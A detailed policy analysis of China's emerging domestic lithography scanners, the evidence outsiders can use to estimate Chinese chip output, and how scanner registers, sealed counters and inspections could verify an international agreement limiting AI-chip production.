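There are two ways to estimate when Chinese-made DUV machines could be used for commercial 7-nanometre production. The first assumes that China will take as long as the rest of the industry did. TSMC began commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018, 30 years after the first DUV research machine and 27 years after ASML's first commercial one. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032, and adding 27 to its first 248-nanometre scanner in 2011 gives 2038. The second compares a Chinese machine with older ASML machines. AI Futures Project considers Yuliangsheng's 2025 machine similar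 to ASML's machines of 2007. After 2007, ASML needed eight years to produce the NXT:1980i and TSMC needed 11 to start 7-nanometre production. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036. The same two methods put commercial EUV production between 2037 and 2044.

These ranges come from choosing different start and end dates in the history of one company, so the real uncertainty is wider. AI Futures Project says China might be faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches failed, can hire ASML's former staff, and has state funding, and because AI may speed up the research. Weaker suppliers and less experienced chipmakers could slow it down.

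The bank UBS expects volume production of Chinese immersion scanners within two to five years, but no EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). This sounds more optimistic than AI Futures Project's forecast because it is about when China will make the scanners in quantity, not when the scanners will make 7-nanometre chips in quantity. UBS also puts China at about the level ASML had reached in 2004. From that starting point, AI Futures Project's product method would give 2037 to 2040 for 7-nanometre production, later than the project's own estimate.

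@lithos_graphein rejects estimates that China will be able to make restricted immersion scanners by 2030, arguing that even Nikon can't break into advanced fabs while ASML keeps selling. Some evidence supports this. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to run a domestic scanner in its fab, and TNW reports that CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion.

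The comparison with Nikon leaves out the Chinese state, which can push fabs to accept worse machines. Since the end of 2025, chipmakers adding capacity in China have had to buy at least half the equipment for it from domestic makers. A fab could meet this quota with etching, deposition and cleaning equipment and keep buying its scanners from ASML, so the quota doesn't guarantee customers for the new Chinese scanners, although Tom's Hardware says it does. Trials at SMIC are better evidence than the quota against a very long delay, because fabs and toolmakers have to solve problems together on real wafers. Most plausibly, Chinese scanners will print coarse layers in volume by about 2030 and critical 7-nanometre layers some years later.

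### What disappears with a domestic machine

| Evidence | For an ASML scanner in China | For a Chinese-made scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Sales figures | ASML publishes them | None, unless the maker chooses to publish |
| Customs records | Month, value and province of arrival | None for the machine, perhaps some for its parts |
| Export licence | Often required, with the buyer's name | None for the machine |
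| Engineers | ASML's staff see where it is and how it runs | Only Chinese staff see it |
| Spare parts | Many come from ASML | Foreign only where Chinese parts fall short |
| Machine data | Some probably reaches ASML | Stays in China |
| Resist and coating machines | Mostly imported | Mostly imported, for now |
| Finished chips | Anyone can buy them and take them apart | The same |

ASML's Chinese sales also become harder to interpret. Until now, a fall in them has suggested that China was adding less capacity. Once domestic scanners are available, it could mean that Chinese fabs are buying those instead. China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 19 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 14 percent in the second, far too much for five domestic scanners to explain. *중국 반도체 '새 장정' 7년…DUV 장비 자립 시동* (박, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that ASML would lose only 2.4 percent of its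 revenue even if China made all the scanners it plans for 2027. A loss that small would not stand out from normal quarterly swings.

### Imported materials and components

Photoresist may be the best remaining measure of output. A fab has to coat a wafer with resist before every exposure, whoever made the scanner. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026) reports that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for immersion resist, and that four Japanese companies sell most of the resist for 193-nanometre light. Resist keeps for only about a year, so fabs can't stockpile it as they can laser modules.

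If each coat takes one millilitre, the 350 immersion scanners assumed in earlier sections, at 1.45 million passes a year each, would use about 508,000 litres a year, or roughly 500 tonnes. Nata Opto-electronic, one of the few Chinese suppliers, has a 50-tonne production line, which could meet only about a tenth of that even at full output, and has sold little from it. For the next few years, Japanese suppliers could therefore estimate China's total immersion passes fairly well from their own sales.

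Outsiders could not tell from resist use which scanners made the passes. If 25 Chinese machines added 11 million passes a year, that would be about 2 percent of the total. A 5 percent error in resist use would be more than twice as large, so it would hide the domestic machines' contribution until there were many more of them.

Shipments of coating machines are a better guide to the number of scanners. These machines, called tracks, coat the wafer with resist, bake it and develop the resist. A fab connects each scanner to a matching track and usually buys them together. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022. If it shipped 20 more immersion tracks to China in a year than ASML and Nikon shipped immersion scanners, the extra tracks might be for Chinese-made scanners. They might also replace older tracks, or go with scanners that one Chinese fab sold to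 another.

Customs data already allow a rough version of this comparison. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) reports monthly imports of lithography machines and photoresist equipment separately. In South Korea both rose steeply in early 2026, as expected when fabs buy them together. If China's track imports rose while its scanner imports fell, that would suggest domestic scanners were replacing imported ones. The comparison will become less reliable as Kingsemi, a Chinese track maker, improves. Its tracks have reached the 28-nanometre class, about the same level as the new scanners.

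Many critical components in Chinese scanners still come from Japan, so a supplier that sold one unit per scanner could count the scanners. Cymer and its Japanese rival Gigaphoton dominate the market for scanner lasers. A Gigaphoton laser in a Chinese scanner would need replacement chambers as the scanner printed, so Gigaphoton could estimate the scanner's use from the number of chambers it supplied. Sources disagree about whether Chinese scanners need foreign lasers. Tom's Hardware describes the best 193-nanometre laser from RSLaser, a Chinese maker, as a prototype for 65-nanometre machines and coarser ones, but TrendForce cites a report that SMEE's immersion scanner already uses an RSLaser source.

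Two people told the Financial Times that Yuliangsheng's machines use Zeiss projection lenses, but Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders suggested that the lenses could come from the second-hand market in China. If so, each probably came from an ASML scanner or its spare parts. A Yuliangsheng machine built around a lens from a dismantled scanner doesn't increase the number of working immersion scanners in China, but an outsider who added Yuliangsheng's output to ASML's past sales would count both the new machine and the dismantled one.

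Outsiders can learn less about output from imports of mask-making equipment. A fab needs a new set of masks for each chip design, and multi-patterning increases the number of masks in the set. According to one published comparison, SMIC's 7-nanometre process uses about 19 masks for self-aligned patterning up to the second metal layer, while a similar process with EUV uses about ten. But one mask can print a thousand wafers or a hundred thousand, so mask production is a better guide to the number of new designs than to output.

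### Filings, staff, satellites and finished chips

Public records such as tenders have helped to check claims about Chinese scanners. TrendForce reported that in December 2025 the Ministry of Science and Technology awarded SMEE a contract of about 110 million yuan ($16 million) for an SSC800/10. The "800" led to rumours that this was the long-awaited scanner for 28-nanometre chips. The specification described a scanner that uses 248-nanometre light, with a resolution of 110 nanometres and an overlay of 15 nanometres, far too coarse for advanced chips. However, a maker that sells directly to a state-owned fab may never publish a tender.

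Company registers list names, capital and addresses, which Reuters used to connect Aishengna to Yuliangsheng. Registers are less useful when an owner keeps founding new companies. 박 reports that people in the industry see Aishengna as a way to move staff and research out of companies under American sanctions. An outsider who watched only SMEE's filings would have missed such a move.

People are harder to hide than companies because they leave career records and publish their work. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight EUV patents in 18 months. UBS treats the rise in Chinese lithography patents as a sign of maturing technology. Patents show what researchers are working on, but a useful invention may be years from use in a scanner or may be kept secret. European privacy law limits how far ASML can fill this gap by tracking its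 former employees.

Satellites can show a new fab under construction, but a scanner installed in an existing building changes nothing on the outside. Even an unusual EUV machine might not be recognisable from outside. Tsinghua University has proposed making the light with a particle accelerator in a ring 100 to 150 metres in circumference, which would be 32 to 48 metres across and fit inside an ordinary factory hall.

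Electricity use is just as imprecise a measure. Suppose an immersion scanner draws 200 kilowatts and a large fab draws 100 megawatts. Adding one scanner would raise the fab's consumption by 0.2 percent, less than a change in the weather might. Power data might reveal a whole new production line, but it wouldn't show who made its scanners.

Taking chips apart remains the best way to learn how good a chip China can make. Engineers can measure line widths and how well the layers align, which is called overlay. If domestic scanners have worse overlay, chips printed on them may show larger errors, although a fab could hide the difference by using those machines only for coarse layers. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, tokenanalyst suggests looking for the tiny marks that fabs print to check overlay, since their design might identify the scanner's maker. Fabs usually put these marks in the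 strips between chips, and cutting the wafer destroys most of them.

Even with a reliable mark, an investigator would need a fairly large sample. If 5 percent of a phone model's processors had a layer printed on a Chinese scanner, the investigator would have to take apart 59 phones for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those processors. That is affordable for phones, but much less so for AI accelerators that stay in Chinese data centres. Finding one would also show only that a domestic scanner was in volume use, not how many there were.

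### Estimating the capacity of a mixed fleet

Once Chinese scanners print chips in volume, the capacity calculation has two parts:

total passes = imported scanners × passes per scanner + Chinese scanners × passes per scanner

An outsider with ASML's service records could know the first part well. The following example assumes an error of 10 percent either way on the 508 million passes of the 350 imported scanners. ASML doesn't share these records today, and even the records may miss some changes to the machines. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, Chinese fabs have used independent engineers to fit better wafer stages, sensors and optical parts.

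The second part is much less certain. New machines run slowly, stop often and need a lot of adjustment, but nobody outside the trials knows how much. The example uses these illustrative cases for one Chinese scanner:

| | Wafers per hour | Productive share of the year | Passes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 60 | 20% | 105,000 |
| Middling | 100 | 50% | 438,000 |
| Good | 150 | 70% | 920,000 |

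The number of Chinese scanners is uncertain too. The next table allows for an error of half in either direction in an outsider's best guess, so a guess of 50 means 25 to 75. The last column shows the case where ASML stopped servicing the imported scanners five years earlier. By the estimates in the previous section, between 29 and 317 of them would still be working.

| Best guess of Chinese scanners | Share of all scanners delivered | Total passes if ASML services the imported ones | Total passes five years after service ends |
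|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 457 to 558 million | 42 to 460 million |
| 50 | 13% | 459 to 627 million | 45 to 529 million |
| 200 | 36% | 467 to 834 million | 53 to 736 million |
| 350 | 50% | 475 to 1,041 million | 60 to 943 million |

As long as ASML services the 350 imported scanners, the highest estimate is 1.2 times the lowest. Adding 350 Chinese scanners would raise that ratio to 2.2. The Chinese scanners would probably contribute less than a quarter of the passes, because each prints much less than an imported one, but they would account for most of the uncertainty. About 76 of them would add as much uncertainty as all the imported scanners.

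Ending service has a far larger effect. Even with no Chinese scanners, the highest estimate becomes 11 times the lowest, and with 350 of them, almost 16 times. Five years without ASML's engineers would reduce what an outsider can know by more than decades of Chinese scanner production at the rate planned for 2027.

The extreme cases in the last column are also more likely than they look. If Aishengna took over the repair of ASML's machines, a supply of good Chinese lenses and lasers would help both its repairs and its own scanners. Both parts of the total would then tend to be high or low together, so their errors would add up instead of partly cancelling out.

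### Whether a small domestic fleet could matter early

The first domestic scanners would add little to China's total chip production. Even if 17 were running, as in the good case, they would make about 16 million passes a year, or 3 percent of what the imported scanners make. They could matter more for AI chips, which need few scanners. On the pessimistic assumptions used earlier, Huawei's 2026 target of 1.6 million AI dies would occupy about 11 ASML scanners.

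Meeting Huawei's target would take more scanners if they were Chinese-made, because those are slower and would probably lower the yield. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that rate, the simple yield formula implies that 30 percent of the largest possible dies would work, somewhat more than the 20 percent assumed earlier. If printing on Chinese scanners doubled the number of defects, the yield would fall to 9 percent. The table shows how many scanners the target would take in each case.

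| Performance of each Chinese scanner | 30% yield | 20% yield | 9% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 98 | 147 | 325 |
| Middling | 23 | 35 | 78 |
| Good | 11 | 17 | 37 |

China plans to have made about 25 immersion scanners by the end of 2027, or a few more if that total excludes Yuliangsheng's. If they performed well, they could meet the whole target at a yield of 20 percent. With middling performance they could print about 1.1 million dies a year, and with poor performance about 270,000. But CXMT and Hua Hong are due to receive some of these machines, and all the figures assume that a scanner still on trial with simpler chips can print the critical layers of a 7-nanometre processor. Under all but the most optimistic of the forecasts above, it is unlikely to be able to do so by 2027.

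A domestic scanner could help sooner by printing coarse layers, which would free an ASML machine for critical ones. Twenty-five middling scanners would do the work of about seven and a half ASML machines, two-thirds of the number Huawei needs to meet its target. This would change little now, because China has more imported scanners than it needs. It would matter more in a fab short of immersion scanners, or after several years without ASML's service.

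The early Chinese machines could matter most to someone trying to find out where China makes its AI chips. A fab with 35 middling Chinese scanners could meet Huawei's target without appearing in ASML's sales, service visits or machine data. At the planned rate, China will not have built that many before 2028, and the fab would still need Japanese resist and most likely Japanese tracks. An outsider looking for it would do better to follow the resist and tracks than to count ASML's scanners.

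## Using lithography records to verify an agreement on chip production

Outsiders have so far had to estimate chip production from records they don't control. An agreement between states could entitle them to some of those records, because each side would open its fabs in return for access to the other's. Several groups of researchers have proposed such agreements, mostly to limit the development of dangerous AI systems. Their proposals often mention fabs and lithography machines but don't specify how anyone would check the production figures.

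### What published proposals ask for

The simplest idea is to send inspectors into fabs to count the machines. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that inspectors who found an EUV machine would know roughly which chips the fab could make. The number of lithography machines, or even the floor area, would put an upper limit on how many chips it could produce. Inspectors could also examine sample chips partway through production to see whether they follow agreed hardware rules. Wasil and colleagues think that the necessary expertise exists but that nobody has settled which standards inspectors should apply. They also warn that inspections are expensive and intrusive, put trade secrets at risk, and could miss violations if the inspectors lack specialised knowledge.

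*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chipmaking machines as well as inspecting fabs. There would be a register of production sites and a chain of custody, in which each company documents every transfer of components. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections with inventory audits as highly feasible within a year, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle. They rate tracking materials and equipment, including EUV machines, as "medium" in feasibility, with a timeline of one to three years. These ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, so they indicate technical feasibility rather than the chance that governments would agree. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

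*Verification for International AI Governance*, by an Oxford-led team including Harack and Trager, mentions tracking EUV machines as a way to find all the relevant fabs, but leaves the subject to others. The paper also warns that letting rival states verify how an advanced chip is made may be politically infeasible until someone finds a way to protect the trade secrets that partly keep companies such as TSMC and Nvidia ahead. This objection is strongest against inspections of the manufacturing process itself. Wafer counts reveal much less, although chipmakers treat them as confidential too.

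*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed rules, in a draft treaty. (Superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans at every mental task.) Under Article VI, an international technical body would coordinate the monitoring of AI chip plants and key inputs, and any plant it could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could sell AI chips to each other fairly freely, but any transfer of the equipment to make them would need the consensus of a governing council. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a plant can keep producing for many more, so a country could join, build up its plants and then leave. For the same reason, the council could cap yearly production.

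Scher and colleagues think monitoring existing production is "quite feasible" because so few companies make the chips and the machines, though they acknowledge that China has its own emerging supply chain. They leave the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

Several of these proposals list only EUV machines. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also lists items such as Zeiss optics and Cymer lasers, but the only scanners it includes are EUV ones. It would track the listed items with barcodes or radio tags and audit their suppliers. SMIC and Huawei make their AI chips on immersion scanners, as the American Enterprise Institute describes, so a register of only EUV scanners would omit all the scanners China is known to use for AI chips.

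Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals. Seven include a register of where finished chips are, but only three include fab inspections and only two include export controls on fab equipment. They don't consider this gap urgent, because a secret fab could not make frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years. They are probably right about secret fabs, but a more immediate risk is that a known fab prints more advanced wafers than it declares. Lithography records could help expose that.

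### A register of scanners with sealed counters

The draft treaty's rules for AI chips are a good model for a scanner register. Each member would list its larger clusters of chips by location, type and, where available, serial number, and update the list at least every 90 days. It would have to announce any transfer 14 days ahead and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, and nobody could salvage parts without permission. The salvage rule suits scanners especially well, because a lens from a retired machine can end up in a new one.

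A scheme for scanners could combine five kinds of record:

| Record | Who supplies it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Register of serial numbers and sites | Chipmakers, with a separate list from each vendor | Missing or undeclared machines |
| Notices of moves and retirements | Chipmakers, 14 days ahead | Machines that leave the register without a good reason |
| Counters of wafers and laser pulses | The scanner, read by inspectors every quarter | Total wafer passes and light used |
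| Sealed daily logs | The fab | Which lots the scanners printed |
| Service records | The vendor | Whether a machine's location and use match the declaration |

The logs need sealing because they are too sensitive and too large to hand over. SEMI expected the lithography area of a fab using EUV in volume production to generate 10 gigabytes of data a minute, or about 5 petabytes a year. Harack and colleagues describe how a cryptographic commitment could help with both problems. Each night a program condenses the day's log into a short string of characters, which the fab sends to the inspectors. Nobody can reconstruct the log from the string, but changing a single entry would produce a different string. Months later the inspectors choose a few days, read those logs inside the fab and recompute the strings. If the new strings match the ones they received, the fab has not changed those logs since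 it sealed them.

A match doesn't prove that a log was true when the fab sealed it. The counters therefore have to be somewhere the fab's staff can't alter them unnoticed, for example in a sealed case under a camera. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, according to agency figures cited by Scher and colleagues. International inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly, according to Uppsala University (2026). Continuous readings might therefore be easier to arrange through an international body than through American and Chinese inspectors visiting each other's fabs.

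Nuclear inspections also show the main danger of a register, which is that inspectors may check only what countries declare. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an early IAEA system concentrated on declared sites, and weaker systems of that period missed some major violations. The strongest later systems have no known major failures. A scanner register would likewise need a right to visit undeclared sites at short notice, satellite images, and protection for whistleblowers.

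### One fab's year under the agreement

The hypothetical fab from earlier sections has ten immersion scanners, which can make about 3.5 million wafer passes a quarter. Suppose an agreement limits it to 40,000 wafers of the 7-nanometre class each quarter. The fab declares exactly that number, at 40 immersion passes each, and 90,000 wafers of an older kind, at ten passes each. It adds 10 percent for test wafers and reprinted layers, for a declared total of 2.75 million passes.

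In January, inspectors walk through the fab, compare the ten serial numbers with the vendor's list, and seal the counters. Their readings over the year are as follows:

| Quarter | Declared passes | Counted passes | Excess over declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.75 million | 2.80 million | 2% |
| Second | 2.75 million | 3.00 million | 9% |
| Third | 2.75 million | 3.50 million | 27% |
| Fourth | 2.75 million | 3.50 million | 27% |

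An excess of 2 percent isn't worth pursuing. The fab attributes the second quarter's excess to a bad batch of resist that forced it to reprint many layers. The inspectors check the logs for those days and find that the same lots were exposed twice for the same layer. The fab's resist purchases also rose to match, so the inspectors accept the explanation.

The fab gives the same reason for the third quarter, but this time the opened logs contain few repeats, and about one exposure in five belongs to lots that the fab never declared. The fab could not have hidden these lots by printing them only on certain days, because it can't know which days the inspectors will choose and each wafer needs passes spread over months. It could have labelled the lots as tests, but then tests and reprints would have risen from 250,000 to a million passes a quarter, and it would have had to explain that increase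 too.

Over the two quarters, the hidden work comes to 1.5 million passes, enough for 37,500 wafers. At the 12 good AI dies per wafer assumed earlier, that is 450,000 dies, more than a quarter of Huawei's target for 2026. If each wafer needed 116 passes, the pessimistic figure used earlier, the total would be about 155,000 dies.

A more careful fab might tamper with the wafer counters to show only the declared total. Counting replacement parts would not expose this. If a laser module lasts a million passes, the hidden work would wear out one and a half modules on top of the usual 11, but the yearly number can vary by about three by chance. The laser's pulse counter would be much better evidence, since it would show far more light than the declared wafers needed. To avoid detection, the fab would have to falsify both counters by the same proportion and hide the resist it had used.

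These checks would not detect a fab that kept within its 40,000 wafers but filled them with AI chips instead of phone processors, because the machines, passes, pulses and parts would all match the declaration. Inspectors might notice a change in the size of the exposure field, or they could examine sample wafers as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Scanner records are therefore much better suited to verifying a limit on leading-edge wafers than a limit on AI chips.

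### Mismatches with innocent causes

Honest fabs would produce mismatches too, and inspectors would need a way to tell them from cheating:

| Mismatch | Innocent cause | Possible deception | Best way to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| More passes than declared | Reprinted layers, or a new process still being tuned | Undeclared wafers | Lot numbers in the sealed logs |
| More laser pulses than the wafers need | A higher dose of light, or laser calibration | An altered wafer counter | Dose settings and resist purchases |
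| A scanner on the vendor's list but not the fab's | An old resale that nobody recorded | A hidden machine | A visit, and the buyer's records |
| New parts in a retired scanner | Preparation for resale | Continued production | The scanner's pulse counter |
| Several days without logs | A software fault or power cut | Deleted records | Counter readings from before and after the gap |

The inspectors would have to decide how large a mismatch deserves an investigation. If they investigated any excess above 5 percent, and mismatches at honest fabs varied around zero with a standard deviation of 3 percent, an honest fab would trigger an investigation about once in 20 quarters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the number of plants making chips finer than 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen in 2023. With 24 such fabs, inspectors would face four or five false alarms a year.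 Raising the threshold to 9 percent would reduce that to one false alarm in about eight years, but a fab could hide almost twice as much.

Even with a 5 percent tolerance, the fab in the example could hide 550,000 passes a year, enough for 13,750 wafers and 165,000 AI dies, or about a tenth of Huawei's target. The same tolerance would be useless for China's total. Five percent of the 508 million passes estimated for its 350 imported scanners is 25 million, while Huawei's whole target would take only about 5.3 million at 40 passes per wafer, or 15.5 million at 116. Inspectors would therefore have to reconcile each fab's records separately. They would also have to include fabs that declare only older chips but have scanners good enough for 7 nanometres, because a list of today's most advanced plants would omit those fabs.

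### ASML as a witness

Inspectors could build a register without ASML, but they would struggle to catch a chipmaker that left a scanner off its declaration. ASML has records of the scanners it sold and repaired. It made them for its own business before any agreement existed, so it had no reason to make them match a fab's later declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the makers of chip-design software would help ensure that customers don't use it in ways that break an agreement.

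ASML would have a financial stake in what it reported. A report of cheating could lead to a ban on its sales and service work in China. If the agreement were the only thing keeping service legal, ASML would have a strong reason to find no violations. It could also lose customers by being too helpful to inspectors, particularly if Nikon or a Chinese company offered to ask those customers fewer questions.

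Beijing has the opposite worry, that ASML would work for Washington. The Dutch government has repeatedly tightened its export rules under American pressure. ASML denies the allegation that it offered to be Washington's "eyes and ears", but the allegation would come up in any negotiation. Chinese officials could reasonably refuse to accept a Dutch company's word on whether a Chinese fab had broken a treaty.

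The inspectorate would not have to rely on ASML's word alone. ASML could deposit a sealed copy of its register with the inspectorate before the fabs submitted theirs, so that neither side could adjust its list to match the other's. An ASML engineer, an inspector and a member of the fab's staff could read the counters together. If the records differed, the inspectorate would visit the fab before making any accusation. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) recommends neutral third-party authorities and privacy-preserving data sharing for a related problem, checking that nobody has tampered with a chip's design or manufacture. It concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, which is a good reason to use ASML's records as one source among several.

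The same rules would have to cover the fabs of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel. Otherwise China would be opening its fabs while its rivals kept theirs closed. An agreement would also remove one of the legal obstacles, because Beijing could approve the transfer of data that its laws now restrict. ASML's engineers would then be reporting with the Chinese government's permission, which would be much safer for them than their position after the spying allegation.

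ASML could not confirm everything, even with full permission. It has no records of Nikon's scanners, it does not learn of some sales between chipmakers, and its software does not detect some replaced parts. Nikon would have to submit its own register, and inspectors would have to trace second-hand machines from the last known owner.

### What a Chinese toolmaker would have to accept

A domestic scanner adds much more uncertainty than an imported one because no outsider sees its sale, repair or data. A company such as Shanghai Aishengna could change that, but it would have to disclose information that is now secret. It would need to give each machine a permanent serial number, name the buyer, and keep service records that inspectors could read.

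Someone would also have to check that Aishengna declared every machine it built. There is a precedent in the INF treaty, a 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles. For 13 years, inspectors could watch the gates of designated factories, weigh every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases x-ray it. A scanner factory would be easier to watch because Aishengna would ship only about one machine every 18 days, based on the 20 planned for 2027. Every scanner needs a projection lens, so inspectors could also count lenses at the companies that make them, although lenses from old ASML machines would complicate the count.

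The counter would be the hardest item. The United States would not trust one that Aishengna had designed alone, nor would China trust one from ASML. Engineers from both sides would probably have to develop a simple device that counts wafers as they enter the machine, without reading anything about the pattern. Harack and colleagues note that work on the verification equipment for the INF treaty began years before anyone signed it, so work on the counter would have to start before the final round of negotiations.

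The toolmaker would have to explain the format of its logs too. The START treaty of 1991, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, similarly required each side to share almost all the data its missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any playback equipment and format information needed to read it.

Aishengna would have good reason to refuse, because Washington could use a list of its customers to decide whom to sanction next. The agreement would need a binding promise that no government would use the register for that purpose. In return, Aishengna might gain legal access to foreign lenses and lasers, provided the council approved the transfers. That offer would be valuable in the next few years, while its machines are still far behind, but much less so once Chinese suppliers had caught up. China's willingness to accept inspections may therefore shrink just as its domestic machines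 begin to matter.

ASML would have to accept the same checks at its own factory. It would have less to lose than Aishengna, because it already publishes its sales, and most of its customers are known.

### Lithography compared with memory, packaging and finished chips

An agreement on AI chips could provide for monitoring at several other points in production. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the production of logic dies and the steps that follow, along with key inputs such as EUV machines.

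| Point of monitoring | What it shows best | When | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Capacity and wafer passes | From the delivery of the machine onwards | Who receives the finished chips |
| HBM production | Memory made mainly for AI accelerators | Before final assembly | Processors waiting in storage |
| Advanced packaging | Dies joined to their memory | Near the end of production | Dies that nobody has packaged yet |
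| Finished chips | Number, owner and location | After production | New capacity under construction |

Scanner records give the earliest warning. The delivery of a scanner can show that a fab is adding capacity long before the machine prints a chip, and the scanner's logs record each wafer weeks or months before its chips go into accelerators. The logs would also reveal a fab that was printing AI dies and storing them until memory became available, which monitors at the packaging plant would miss.

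Packaging and HBM production are much better than lithography for identifying AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used most of the world's packaging and HBM capacity in 2025 but only a small share of its advanced logic wafers. An inspector beside a lithography scanner would mostly see parts for phones and computers.

Scanner records cannot show where a chip goes after it leaves the fab. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. TSMC's logs could have been accurate for every one of those wafers, because the deception was about who the customer was. CSIS also cites estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets. Only a register of finished chips, with checks on their location, could catch such cases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* judges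 such a register feasible in the near term. Together, scanner counters, inspections of packaging plants and a chip register would cover most of the route from wafer to data centre.

### Whether any government has adopted this

As of early December 2026, no government had publicly adopted a scanner register or used wafer counters to verify an agreement on chip production. The closest existing measures, export licences and the records exporters must keep, cover sales. The proposed MATCH Act would require American officials to identify China's advanced fabs every year, but it would not give them access to the machines. Another American bill, the Chip Security Act, would require security features such as location checks in exported AI chips.

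Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. The treaty would also have to cover Taiwan, whose status Beijing disputes, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips there. They cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement that also involves the United States.

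ASML and one willing chipmaker outside China could begin some of this work without a treaty. They could seal a few counters, keep daily commitments for a year and measure how far an honest fab's declarations differ from its counter readings. Any threshold for suspicion, including the 5 percent used above, is a guess until someone has done that.
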